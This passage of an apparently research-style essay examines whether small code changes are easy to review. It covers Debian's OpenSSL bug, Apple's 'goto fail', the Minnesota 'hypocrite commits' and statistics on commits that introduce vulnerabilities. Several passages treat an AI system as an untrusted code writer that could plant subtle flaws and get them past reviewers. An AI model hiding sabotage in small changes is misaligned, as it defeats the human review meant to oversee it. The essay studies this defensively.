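Debian, a widely used version of Linux, packages and sometimes alters software written by other projects. *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (Edge, 2008), an article on the Linux news site LWN, describes one such alteration. In April 2006, a user reported that a memory-checking tool gave warnings about OpenSSL, which many programs use for encryption. OpenSSL was using memory before anything had been stored in it, which is usually a mistake. The warnings pointed to two places in the code that generates random numbers. Each contained the same instruction, `MD_Update(&m,buf,j);`, and Debian's maintainer disabled both.

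One of the two lines was safe to remove, and OpenSSL's developers had already marked it as optional, but the other mixed fresh randomness into the generator. According to a reader's comment at Financial Cryptography (2008), the original report covered only the harmless line, and disabling the other left an essential function doing nothing.

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess. On the affected systems, the standard tool could produce only 32,767 different SSH keys of any given type and size, according to *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (2008). At one guess a second, an attacker could try them all in about nine hours. Debian's official warning, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), strongly recommended that users replace every key that the faulty versions had generated. For one type of key, using it on an affected system was enough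 to compromise it.

Before making the change, the maintainer asked for advice on the OpenSSL developers' mailing list. He quoted the code in the two places and proposed removing it, but admitted that he had "no idea what effect this really has". A contributor, ASK, later reposted the question to a cryptography mailing list and guessed that nobody at OpenSSL had looked up the code. In a second-hand account, Andres P (2010) says that one OpenSSL developer did reply and favoured the change if it would quieten the tool's warnings.

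Luciano Bello discovered the flaw, and Debian announced it on 13 May 2008. When the flaw began is less clear. Debian's *valgrind-clean the RNG* (2006) records that the maintainer closed the user's report on 14 May 2006, which would mean the flaw lasted a day short of two years. But Weimer names a later version, uploaded that September, as the first vulnerable one, which would mean it lasted about 20 months.

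Of the five cases, this one is the strongest evidence against the idea that small changes are easy to check. The author was honest, said he was unsure and showed two short pieces of code to people who should have understood them. But the difference between the two lines lay in the functions around them, so reading the lines more carefully wouldn't have helped anyone who didn't open the rest of the file.

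### Apple, 2014: "goto fail"

When a phone connects to a secure website, it checks a signature to make sure that it has reached the right server. Apple's code for this check contained one extra line. Simplified, it looked like this:

```
if (step 1 fails)
    goto fail;
if (step 2 fails)
    goto fail;
    goto fail;
if (step 3 fails)
    goto fail;
check the signature
```

The instruction `goto fail` jumps to the end of the function, which then reports whether it has found an error. The second of the two copies looks as if it belongs to step 2, but it has no condition attached, so the program always jumps when it reaches it. By then step 2 has succeeded, so the function reports no error without checking the signature. Adam Langley, who worked on the Chromium browser, explained this in *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (ImperialViolet, 2014). An attacker who could get between a phone and a website could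 pose as the website and read everything that passed. Chrome and Firefox used other code and were not affected.

Apple has never said publicly who reviewed the line, if anyone did. The flaw was in iPhones from September 2012 until Apple released a fix on 21 February 2014, about 17 months later. It seems to have reached Mac computers only with version 10.9 of their operating system. Apple gave no details with the fix, but it had already published source code containing the extra line, and outsiders had found the line by the next day. Langley tried a short program with the same fault in two widely used compilers, and neither gave a warning, even with the setting meant to turn on all warnings. He was confident that his own colleagues would have caught such a line in review.

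The computer scientist Steven Bellovin agreed in *Goto Fail* (2014) that any programmer who looked at the line would see that something was wrong. He thought the single equals sign of 2003 was much harder to spot. He also noted that a standard tool for finding code that tests never run would have shown that nothing after the extra line was running.

Langley believed the flaw was an accident. Bellovin leaned the same way, because a duplicated line is a common copying error and would be clumsy sabotage, though he found it a little suspicious that the flaw helped with an otherwise difficult attack. In *Was the iOS SSL Flaw Deliberate?* (Schneier on Security, 2014), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that he had no idea, but that a deliberate flaw would look exactly like this one. Apple could probably have determined whether it was deliberate from its internal records of who made the change.

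### What known cases leave out

These cases leave little doubt that one or two lines can create a serious vulnerability. They are weaker evidence that sabotage through small changes succeeds, because defenders removed the Linux and PHP backdoors before any release, and xz's stray full stop probably affected very few people. The two small edits that exposed large numbers of people were apparently accidents.

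These cases also provide little evidence of how often ordinary review catches bad changes. The intruders in the Linux and PHP cases never submitted their changes for review, and Jia Tan could merge without it. Independent people approved the libarchive edit and the request to OSS-Fuzz, and at least one OpenSSL developer reportedly endorsed Debian's change. Review failed in all three of those instances, but a bad patch that is rejected rarely becomes famous, so successes would be missing from the record however common they were.

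The flaws often came to light through something other than the normal review of a change, such as a nightly comparison of two copies or an engineer's curiosity about slow logins. This is partly a result of how people select the cases, since a flaw stopped in review leaves nothing for anyone else to discover.

A more serious problem is that the public record includes only discovered flaws. Suppose saboteurs planted ten flaws in small changes and ten in large ones, and defenders found two of the small and eight of the large. The record would then suggest that saboteurs preferred large changes, even though they used both equally. Famous cases may mislead in the opposite direction, because people like to retell stories of disasters caused by a one-character change.

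Some sabotage may have been recorded as accidental, because a planted flaw can pass for a copying error. The better the disguise, the more likely this is, so the known attacks probably overrepresent clumsy ones like the PHP commits. More case reports would not fix this, because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. Researchers do know the number when they plant the flaws themselves, as in the study of "hypocrite commits" sent to Linux maintainers.

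## Field experiment: the "hypocrite commits" sent to Linux maintainers

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota emailed deliberately flawed patches to Linux maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into each part of Linux. The maintainers didn't know they were taking part in an experiment. In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu call such patches "hypocrite commits", small patches that each fix a minor problem but create a much more serious one.

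### The question and the three patches

Wu and Lu wanted to know whether a stranger could get a vulnerability into an open-source project in this way. They assumed maintainers would not accept large changes or new features from strangers, which left only small fixes. They called a patch minor if it changed fewer than 30 lines and added no new feature or function. They chose 30 because earlier studies had found that more than 70% of bug-fixing patches are shorter than that. Since the median Linux change is 32 lines, nearly half of all Linux changes would meet the size condition.

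The three patches were each under five lines, far below the limit. According to the paper, each fixed a real but minor bug and would also have introduced a use-after-free flaw, in which a program frees a piece of memory but keeps using it. By then the memory may hold other data, which an attacker can sometimes choose.

The researchers sent the patches from an anonymous Gmail account and asked for feedback. If a maintainer replied that a flawed patch looked good, they would immediately point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to merge the patch, and supply a correct version they had already prepared. Wu and Lu write that the maintainers agreed in all three cases not to go ahead, and that none of the flawed patches became a commit in any branch of Linux. They didn't test whether an attacker could exploit the three flaws, and they concede that the flaws may not be exploitable.

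### Who stopped the patches

Wu and Lu took the result as proof that planting flaws in Linux is practical. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, made up of kernel developers who advise the non-profit behind Linux, investigated and reached nearly the opposite conclusion in May 2021. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* quotes the Board as writing that Linux developers had "caught, or ignored" every invalid patch and that review had "worked as intended".

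Both sides agree that no flawed patch got into Linux. The paper gives the impression that maintainers approved the patches and the researchers then stopped them, which would mean that review had failed. The Board instead credits the Linux developers with stopping them.

The researchers' side later moved towards the Board's version. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the University of Minnesota department called the Board's findings comprehensive, apart from one missing email address, and agreed that the patches never made it "past the review stage". Lu sent a message that opens with the same words as the statement, and Kees Cook, a kernel developer and Board member, replied to it on the developers' mailing list. In an earlier letter, the researchers had said only that the patches were "discussed and stopped" in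 online exchanges, which fits either account.

I would be wrong, though, to read "caught, or ignored" as a perfect catch rate.

An ignored patch doesn't show that a developer caught the flaw, because the developer may never have read it. Linux developers also leave some honest patches unanswered. But at least one reviewer spent time trying to mentor the supposed newcomer, according to a commenter's description of the Board's report in the LWN discussion *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021).

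Sources disagree on the number of patches. The Board's timeline, which Cook quoted on the mailing list, lists five messages sent under false identities between 4 and 21 August 2020. The University of Minnesota counts only the four sent from 9 August onwards and describes one of those as valid, which leaves three flawed patches, as in the paper. Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"* reports five flawed patches, and Desde Linux's *Audit completed for all patches submitted by the University of Minnesota* reports four. Three seems the most likely figure, because the people who wrote the patches gave it twice.

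### A catch rate from past flaws

Wu and Lu also estimated how often Linux review stops use-after-free flaws in general. For this they used past patches, so the estimate doesn't depend on what happened to their own three. They defined the catch rate as:

catch rate = flaws stopped in review ÷ (flaws stopped in review + flaws merged and later found)

In the baseline period, January 2015 to August 2020, reviewers stopped 56.6% of known flaws of this type and merged the other 43.4%.

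Wu and Lu call their figure an upper bound because nobody can count merged flaws that are still undiscovered. Any further discovery from those years lowers the rate. For example, if another 434 were still hidden in Linux, reviewers would have stopped 566 out of 1,434, or about 39%.

The choice of data may also have raised the catch rate. Elsewhere in the paper, the baseline covers only merged flaws that people found by hand or with tools that analyse code without running it, and leaves out flaws found by fuzzing, the kind of automated testing that Google's OSS-Fuzz does. If the catch rate uses the same baseline, it omits some flaws that reviewers are known to have missed.

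The true rate could be higher than 56.6% if the count of flaws that review stopped is incomplete. Some of those flaws are easy to overlook, because a maintainer might reject a flawed patch for being badly written, or the author might correct the flaw in a second version without mentioning it. The 56.6% figure is therefore only a probable upper limit.

The past flaws were accidental, as far as anyone knows. Wu and Lu use their catch rate to estimate the chance that maintainers would catch a hypocrite commit, but a saboteur can choose where to put a flaw and how to explain the patch, so the catch rate for planted flaws could be much lower. The rate for past flaws suggests that Linux review misses a large share of them, but it combines patches of all sizes, so it doesn't show whether the share is larger in small patches.

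### The missing consent

The university's ethics board reviewed the experiment's procedures, decided that the experiment was not research on human subjects and issued a formal exemption. Wu and Lu argued that they were studying the review process, not the people in it. They collected no personal data and kept the patches short, partly to save the maintainers' time.

Before the paper appeared, Sarah Jamie Lewis and other researchers objected in a letter to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had accepted it. In the letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, which the Board dates to 1 December 2020, they argued that open-source developers had been the subjects of an experiment. One of the four researchers who first complained later explained the objection in the LWN discussion. He wrote that an experiment can harm people by wasting their time, and that this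 one also deceived them on purpose. In his view, researchers need informed consent or, in rare cases where asking for it would defeat an important study, close supervision by an independent committee.

Another commenter thought the comparison with medical experiments was exaggerated. He pointed out that companies send their own staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks, without asking each employee first. A third replied that someone senior authorises those tests and employees have usually agreed to terms that allow them. Nobody with authority over Linux had approved the Minnesota patches.

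Two reviewers for the conference voted to accept the paper and two gave it a weaker "accept", which put it in the top 5% of submissions, according to Corbet (2021) in *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper*. The authors had withdrawn the paper by the time IEEE S&P (2021) published its statement on 6 May. The conference's chairs also announced an ethics review board for the following year.

### The ban and the second review

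The dispute became public because of five patches that the Minnesota group sent on 6 April 2021 as part of a later project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, thought they were more of the same experiment. "Please stop submitting known-invalid patches," he wrote, as quoted in LinuxReviews' *Linux Kernel Developers Were Not Amused By Faulty Patches*. He banned the university from contributing and proposed to undo all its earlier work. In its *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research*, dated 21 April 2021, the department suspended the research and promised an investigation.

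The University of Minnesota maintains that the group sent the April patches in good faith, though it admits they were unnecessary and of poor quality. If so, one of the most experienced Linux developers mistook poor code for sabotage. The group's history gave him good reason to be suspicious, but he could not tell from the diffs whether the patches were sent in good faith. Another developer, Pavel Machek, later complained that the maintainers were still describing the university's commits as "bad faith" at the end of April. Cook agreed that the wording should have distinguished intentional flaws from accidental ones.

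Lu, Wu and a colleague, Aditya Pakki, apologised on 24 April in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021). They said they had not asked the maintainers for permission because the maintainers would then have been watching for the patches. They accepted that they had wasted the community's effort and should have found a way to consult it.

Meanwhile, Linux developers re-read the university's earlier commits. Neowin gives the Board's results:

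| Result of the second review | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Already fixed by later commits | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Made before the research group existed | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |
| Total | 435 |

The Board thanked 85 developers for reviewing the commits. Theodore Ts'o explained in the LWN discussion that when the reviewers found a commit was sound, Kroah-Hartman dropped his proposal to undo it. According to Desde Linux, the reviewers found mistakes but no sign of malice.

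These commits offer more evidence about ordinary review than the experiment does. All 435 had passed review once, yet 64 of them (about 15%) contained mistakes that needed fixing. Of those, 39 were still unfixed when developers, now with a reason to be suspicious, reviewed the commits again. Many of the mistakes may have had nothing to do with security, and the counts don't give a catch rate because they leave out flawed patches that the first reviewers rejected. But they show that a second, more determined review can find many mistakes that the first one missed.

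### How much three patches can show

Three patches are too few to estimate how often reviewers catch such flaws. If reviewers catch 56.6% of them and each patch is an independent test, they would catch all three about 18% of the time and miss all three about 8% of the time. So even if everyone agreed on what the maintainers had noticed, neither result would rule out the baseline rate, or many rates above and below it.

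Wu and Lu also sent no large patches for comparison, so we can't tell from their results whether small size made the flaws easier or harder to catch. Reviewers might have caught or missed the same flaws in a 500-line patch. Wu and Lu also chose the places for their three patches carefully, so these don't represent small patches in general, even though the pair traced 138 past Linux vulnerabilities to accidental mistakes in minor patches.

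The maintainers' attitude to the sender also matters. Wu and Lu report that Linux developers assume contributors mean well and regard harmful patches as rare mistakes. The developers told them that Linux is built on trust and that they try to treat everyone equally. A team that treats an AI system as an untrusted code writer does not assume good intent and might catch more harmful changes. But the patches in the experiment came from an unknown Gmail account, and reviewers might look less closely at code from an AI system that had already given them hundreds of useful changes.

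### A version with consent

A better experiment would first get permission from the people who run the project and the maintainers who would read the patches. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* welcome transparent research and encourage researchers to share early findings. Cook (2022), in *Add Researcher Guidelines*, describes the guidelines as the Board's follow-up to the Minnesota incident.

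Maintainers can consent to an experiment without being told which patches are flawed. They could agree to receive some planted flaws over the next year, mixed in with ordinary work, and could leave at any time. A person they trust would know about every planted flaw and be able to block a merge. An independent ethics committee would supervise the study, and the researchers would pay reviewers for their time.

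The maintainers would probably read more carefully than usual, as the Minnesota researchers feared, so the measured catch rates might be too high. But the experiment could still compare small patches with large ones if the extra care affected both about equally. The experimenters would put the same kinds of flaw into both and assign the patches to reviewers at random. They would also include sound patches of each size, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would appear to catch every flaw. They would decide in advance what counts as a catch, and would record ignored patches separately from those in which somebody identified the flaw.

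Such a study would need far more than three patches. By a standard calculation, it would need about 93 flawed patches of each size, plus the sound ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50% and 70%. Reviewing that many is a lot to ask of volunteers, so it would be more practical to run the study at a company with paid reviewers or in a laboratory with a copy of a real project.

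## Repository statistics: how large the changes that introduce vulnerabilities are

The history of Linux contains thousands of accidental flaws, so researchers can study them without asking reviewers to read hundreds of flawed patches, as a controlled study would require. Because Git keeps every commit, they can start from a security flaw that developers have fixed, find the commit that introduced it (the vulnerability-introducing commit), and count that commit's lines. Finding this commit is difficult, and mistakes make the size figures less accurate.

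### Tracing a flaw to its source

Most tracing relies on SZZ, a method named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who introduced it in 2005. Suppose the concert hall notices that its door program turns away 18-year-olds, and a programmer replaces `age > 18` with `age >= 18`. The fix removes the faulty line, and Git can show which commit last changed that line, in this case the one that deleted the equals sign. SZZ repeats this lookup for every line the fix removed, and usually discards commits newer than the bug report.

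The method assumes that a fix removes the faulty lines, but often the fault is missing code. If the door program had never checked ages, the fix would only add a check, leaving no removed line to look up. In *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 557 recent vulnerability fixes, of which 87 (16%) removed no lines. Even when a fix does remove a line, the last commit to change that line may only have adjusted its spacing, years after the real mistake.

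The fault may also come from a commit to a different file from the one later fixed. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Linux commit that changed a number shared by several files. Each of those files then needed a unit conversion, and the developer forgot one. The later fix corrected that file, which the faulty commit had not touched.

Lyu and colleagues could test SZZ at scale because Linux developers have labelled many of their fixes since October 2013. The label, "Fixes:", names the commit that caused the problem, and reviewers see it along with the patch. On 76,046 pairs of fixes and faulty commits, six versions of SZZ each found 40% to 60% of the faulty commits, and 40% to 60% of the commits each version flagged were correct. More than 13% of the faulty commits shared no file with their fix.

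Qi and colleagues designed a newer version, D-SZZ, that can handle fixes that only add lines. They studied 125 security fixes and listed the usual patterns, such as adding a check, correcting a value or enlarging a block of memory. If a fix adds a check on the variable `maxRank`, D-SZZ finds the nearest earlier mention of `maxRank` in code the fix didn't change. From there it searches forward through the old version for the first statement that uses the variable. It then traces that statement through the project's history, skipping later commits that altered it only slightly.

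Three of the researchers traced the 557 flaws by hand for comparison. D-SZZ found the right commit for 72.7% of them, compared with 59.1% for the best earlier method, but only 28.8% of the commits it flagged were correct. On a set of Linux fixes, it found the right commit for 59.9%, and 34.2% of the commits it flagged were correct. LLMBisect, which uses a language model to pick a single commit for each fix, was right 66.2% of the time on Linux but 36.7% of the time on the 557 flaws. Qi and colleagues think the Linux score is probably due to unusually detailed commit messages, which identify the commit at fault.

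Tracing vulnerabilities to the wrong commits may distort the size figures, because a large commit has more lines that can be wrongly identified as the source. Suppose a project has 1,000 commits of 20 lines and 1,000 of 400 lines. About 95% of the lines come from the larger commits, so picking lines at random would nearly always lead to a large commit, even if small commits had introduced half the vulnerabilities. Real tracing methods are much better than random, but their mistakes probably make the commits that introduce vulnerabilities look larger than they are.

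### Linux vulnerabilities since 2024

In February 2024, the Linux project began issuing its own CVE numbers, which identify entries in the main public list of security flaws. Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, analysed 6,464 vulnerabilities that the project has listed since then. They compared the commits that introduced the vulnerabilities with the commits that fixed them:

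| Lines added | Introducing commits | Fixing commits |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 14 | 2 |
| Median | 56 | 4 |
| Upper quartile | 239 | 9 |
| Mean | 575 | 9 |
| Largest | 204,645 | 423 |

For commits that introduce vulnerabilities, the paper's text gives medians of 94 added lines and three files, but its table gives 56 lines and two files. The figures here come from the table, which covers the whole distribution.

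When a four-line patch fixes a serious flaw, the change that introduced the flaw was usually much longer. The mean size of commits that introduce vulnerabilities is ten times the median because a few are enormous. An operating systems engineer and a security engineer read 23 of the large ones. One commit added the entire OCFS2 file system, with over 24,000 lines across 55 files. Another caused a vulnerability by renaming variables in display code. Nearly all of the 23 either added a complete feature or reorganised existing code, and most were careful work that later turned out to fail in unusual situations.

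Przymus and colleagues conclude that vulnerabilities "seldom originate from isolated mistakes" and suggest that large, wide-ranging commits may need closer review. But the two engineers read only large commits, and the table includes many small ones. About a quarter of the introducing commits added 14 lines or fewer, and more than half added fewer than 100, so a team that skimmed every change adding fewer than 100 lines would have skimmed most of the commits that introduced these Linux vulnerabilities.

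The changes that reviewers saw may have been even smaller. Linux maintainers often squash several patches into one commit before merging. If they squash five 40-line patches, the history shows a single 200-line commit, although the flaw may have been in just one of the patches.

Linux's Git history also starts only in April 2005, when Linus Torvalds moved the project from BitKeeper and put all the existing code into one commit, without its earlier history. Tracing an older flaw therefore ends at that commit, whatever the size of the change that caused it. Linux already had millions of lines by then, far more than the largest commit in the table, so Przymus and colleagues probably left the 2005 commit out of their size figures. That would keep it from inflating the mean, but the sizes of the changes that introduced the older flaws would still be unknown.

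### Why the Minnesota count is lower

Wu and Lu, at the University of Minnesota, reported a share that looks much smaller. They ran a script over the listed Linux vulnerabilities whose introducing and fixing commits were both available, and attributed 138 of them (9.8%) to minor patches, which implies a total of about 1,400.

The Minnesota study counted a patch as minor only if it was under 30 lines and added no features. A 20-line commit that adds a new setting would count as small in the 2026 table but not as a minor patch. The Minnesota figure is therefore the share of vulnerabilities that came from small repairs, and small changes of every kind would account for more. Going by the quartiles, between a quarter and a half of the commits that introduced vulnerabilities in the 2026 study added fewer than 30 lines.

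The two studies also counted different things. If one huge commit introduced ten vulnerabilities, Wu and Lu's percentage would include all ten, but the 2026 table seems to count the commit once. The list of vulnerabilities has changed too. Between 2006 and 2018, Linux received about 84 CVE numbers a year. The project now issues about 14 a day, because its policy is to assign one to any change that fixes "a weakness or an unexpected result". Many of the newer entries might not have counted as vulnerabilities when Wu and Lu ran their script.

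Neither percentage shows how likely a small change is to introduce a vulnerability. Suppose small changes introduce 25% of vulnerabilities. They are safer than average if they make up half of all changes, and more dangerous than average if they make up a tenth. Estimating the risk requires comparing the changes that introduced vulnerabilities with changes that did no known harm.

### Comparisons with harmless changes

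*When a Patch Goes Bad* (Meneely, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2013) made this comparison for the Apache web server, tracing 68 vulnerabilities by hand to 124 commits over 17 years. On average, these commits changed more than twice as many lines as other commits, and the difference remained after adjusting for the amount of code. Tracing by hand avoids many of SZZ's mistakes. But a few enormous commits can raise an average a lot, as they do in Linux, so the difference between typical commits may be smaller.

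*Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) reports a similar pattern in much more data. It covers 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects, of which 413 (about one in 650) were vulnerable changes. The likelihood of a vulnerability rose with the number of lines changed. Its sample of review requests probably includes many flaws that reviewers noticed, whereas the Apache sample contains only flaws that got into the code. Because both samples show a similar pattern, it is less likely that either result comes from how the researchers found the flaws.

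Size was one of several warning signs. In the ten projects, changes by less experienced contributors were between 1.8 and 24 times as likely to be vulnerable. Modified files were also more likely to contain vulnerabilities than new files. Small changes mostly modify existing files, which partly offsets the lower risk that comes with their size.

Research on software bugs in general also finds that the size of a change helps predict whether it contains a bug. Just-in-time defect prediction uses a model to estimate that likelihood when someone submits the change. According to *KG-Commit* (2026), the now-standard measures come from a 2013 study by Kamei and colleagues and cover the size of a change, how widely it is spread across the code, the history of that code and the author's experience. One predictor, LApredict, uses only the number of added lines. *Bridging Expert Knowledge with Deep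 Learning Techniques for Just-In-Time Defect Prediction* (2024) explains that LApredict assigns a higher probability of a bug to commits that add more lines.

Engineers at Amazon's Prime Video got a less favourable result for size. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, acknowledge that size and complexity were the strongest predictors in Kamei's work. They then compared 149 commits that had caused incidents with 2,831 that had not:

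| What the model could use | Risky commits it found | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of change only | 61% | 54% |
| Structure and complexity of the code only | 78% | 85% |

Kurup and colleagues call the amount of change a noisy predictor. It is still far better than random warnings, which would be right about 5% of the time because only 5% of the commits were risky. The researchers also averaged line counts across the files in each commit, so a commit that changed ten lines in each of 50 files would have looked like a ten-line change. This may have made size seem less useful than it is.

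Security flaws are much harder to predict because they are rare. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on more than a million commits from Linux and the video software FFmpeg. Earlier tests had compared vulnerable commits only with commits that fixed vulnerabilities, in roughly equal numbers. The full history of Linux has about one vulnerable commit for every 217 others. The average score for Linux fell from 0.805 in the old kind of test to 0.016 in the realistic one, where a perfect predictor would score 1 and random guessing about 0.005.

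A reviewer who knows only the size of a commit has even less information than most of these methods, which also use things like the code and the commit message. Even if large Linux commits were four times as likely as the average commit to introduce a vulnerability, about 98% of them would not introduce one. Size can help a team decide which changes to review first, but it can't show which ones are dangerous.

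### Risk per change and risk per line

A higher risk in large changes doesn't show that a team should spend its time on them. Suppose a project merges 1,000 changes of 20 lines and 1,000 changes of 400 lines:

| | 20-line changes | 400-line changes |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes | 10 | 40 |
| Risk per change | 1% | 4% |
| Total lines | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| Flaws per 1,000 lines | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Each large change is four times as risky as a small one, but the small changes contain five times as many flaws per line. The risk per change is the right figure for deciding whether to release a particular change, while the risk per line is more useful to a team dividing up its reviewing time. With time to read 20,000 lines, reviewers could read all the small changes, which contain ten flaws, or 50 of the large ones, which contain two on average. The two kinds would be equally worth reading only if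 a large change were 20 times as risky as a small one.

Researchers in defect prediction make a similar adjustment, called effort-aware evaluation. It ranks changes by the likelihood of a defect per unit of inspection effort, as *KG-Commit* describes. A predictor that puts the largest changes first may find many flawed changes but still use reviewers' time poorly.

Line count is only a rough measure of review effort, though. A reviewer may have to read 300 surrounding lines to check a two-line edit properly, but may need only a minute to check a long list of sample data. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice the same share of flaws in changes of both sizes.

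The Linux figures allow a rough check on whether the invented example is realistic. By the median given earlier, half of all Linux changes have 32 lines or fewer. The quartiles from Przymus and colleagues imply that between 25% and 50% of introducing commits added 32 lines or fewer. The longer half of Linux changes would then account for the other 50% to 75% of introducing commits, at most three times as many as the shorter half. But the longer half almost certainly contains far more than three times as many lines.

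This estimate combines figures from different periods, and lines may not have been counted the same way in each. If it is roughly right, a small change to Linux is somewhat less likely to introduce a vulnerability than a large one, but small changes introduce more vulnerabilities per line. The statistics are then little reason to skim small changes, even in a project where every author is honest.

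### Accidental flaws and chosen sizes

As far as anyone knows, almost all the flaws in these studies were accidents, but a few planted ones could be among them without visibly changing the statistics. If 20 of the 6,464 Linux vulnerabilities were deliberate, and all 20 came from one-line edits, they would be 0.3% of the total and would barely move the lower quartile of change size. Recent sabotage may also be missing from the data, since the median time between a vulnerability's introduction and its fix was about 5.4 years across the Linux versions that Przymus and colleagues studied.

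The sizes of changes with accidental flaws also can't show what size of change a saboteur would hide a flaw in, because a saboteur chooses the size.

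## Controlled experiments: whether reviewers find more in small changes

Unlike a project's history, an experiment with planted flaws can show how many each reviewer missed.

Reviewers may miss a flaw because there is too much to read, or because they don't know the code outside the diff. A shorter diff reduces the reading but doesn't help the reviewer understand the rest of the program. Most experiments on review test only one of these problems, and some of their participants missed flaws for other reasons.

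### A small change and two large ones

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019), Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 people, nearly all professional developers, review three changes to a text editor, one small and two large. The small change let users rearrange the columns in a list of files. One large change reorganised how the editor handles files, and the other extended its search feature. The flaws in the changes ranged from misspelled messages to a fault that could make the program stall, and the researchers had planted most of them.

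| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown, with some context | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Flaws | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Average share found | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Average time | 8.5 minutes | 24 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Time per line | 16 seconds | 3 seconds | 7 seconds |

The three flaws in the small change may have been easier to find, so the researchers also compared flaws of a single kind. The small change included a function that moves a column from one position to another, and a call that gave it the two positions in the wrong order. Of the 50 reviewers, 38 (76%) noticed the swap. Large change A contained two swaps of the same kind, and reviewers noticed them only 32% to 40% of the time.

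Everyone reviewed the small change first, as a warm-up, so tiredness might have lowered the results for the large ones. But reviewers who read change A last found the swaps about as often as those who read it second, which suggests that tiredness had little effect.

Change size clearly mattered in this experiment, but Baum and colleagues couldn't tell whether the large changes overloaded the reviewers or the reviewers put less effort into them. If overload were the cause, the extra length should have hurt reviewers with weaker working memory the most, but the data showed no reliable sign of that.

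Reviewers spent eight and a half minutes on the 31-line change and found 59% of its flaws. A team that only glances at small changes before approving them can't expect to find the same share. The experiment supports the claim that small changes are easier to check, but it didn't test whether they need less review time per line.

### Lines per review at Cisco

SmartBear, a company that sells review software, reported a similar pattern in real work. It used its own tool to collect data on 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco over ten months. According to its article in CM Crossroads, reviewers found far fewer flaws per 1,000 lines once a change exceeded 200 lines. SmartBear recommends limiting a review to 200 lines, or 400 at the very most, and reading no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It concludes that a reviewer who reads more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the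 code at all. The participants in Baum's experiment read change A at about 1,200 lines an hour, although much of it was code that had only moved.

The Cisco study was observational, and nobody knew how many flaws the changes contained, so it couldn't measure the share that reviewers caught. SmartBear instead used flaws found per 1,000 lines to measure how well reviewers did, and that number varied with change size. The measure works only if large and small changes have equally many flaws per line, and the rough estimate for Linux suggests that large changes have fewer. Suppose a 100-line change contains five flaws and a 1,000-line change contains 20. A reviewer who finds half the flaws in each will record 25 per 1,000 lines in the small change and 10 in the large one, despite doing equally well on both.

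In about 15% of the reviews in the study, the author had added notes for the reviewers beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any flaws in these changes. SmartBear considered two possible reasons. The authors might have found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes might have led reviewers to check only what the author mentioned. SmartBear read 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and looked at other parts of the code. The lack of findings is therefore reassuring when the author is honest. But an untrusted code writer that had planted a flaw would have no reason to fix it while explaining the change, so a lack of findings would be much weaker evidence that its code was sound.

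### The same change in one piece or two

Teams usually make changes smaller by splitting larger ones, which leaves the total amount of reading about the same. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase et al., 2019) tested whether splitting helps. Its 28 participants, 12 developers and 16 graduate students, reviewed a change to a simple arcade game that covered about 100 lines across seven files and contained three planted flaws. Half received the change as one pull request. The others received it as two, the first adding new behaviour for one of the game's enemies and the second reorganising the code for all the enemies.

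The 14 people who reviewed the whole change found 20 flaws between them, out of a possible 42. The 14 who reviewed it in two parts found 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). Both groups took about 14 minutes on average.

The groups did differ in false alarms, where a reviewer reports a problem in sound code. The group with the whole change raised six and the other group raised one (p = 0.03). For instance, one reviewer of the whole change complained that a variable was never used, although the program needed it to count a loop's repetitions. Fewer false alarms would save authors time and might make them take the remaining warnings more seriously. But this evidence is weak because there were only seven false alarms in all. The researchers also tested many outcomes without adjusting for their number, which makes a single result with p = 0.03 less surprising.

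In this experiment, the size of each piece made no measurable difference to the flaws found. This doesn't contradict Baum's result, because Baum's team compared 31 lines with several hundred, whereas this change was already at the length that Google calls reasonable before anyone split it. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit.

The participants also knew the surrounding code unusually well. Each had added three features to the game before the review, and they could browse all of its roughly 3,000 lines while reviewing. People in Baum's experiment had never worked on the editor and could see only the changed methods, and the researchers had deliberately chosen flaws that a reviewer could find without seeing other files. Baum's experiment therefore couldn't measure how often reviewers miss flaws that depend on other files.

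### Security flaws in plain view

Some reviewers miss a flaw even when a diff of moderate length contains everything they need to find it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people to review a new feature for managing employees' holidays. Each participant saw one of two versions, 137 or 145 lines long, and both versions failed to check something a user typed in.

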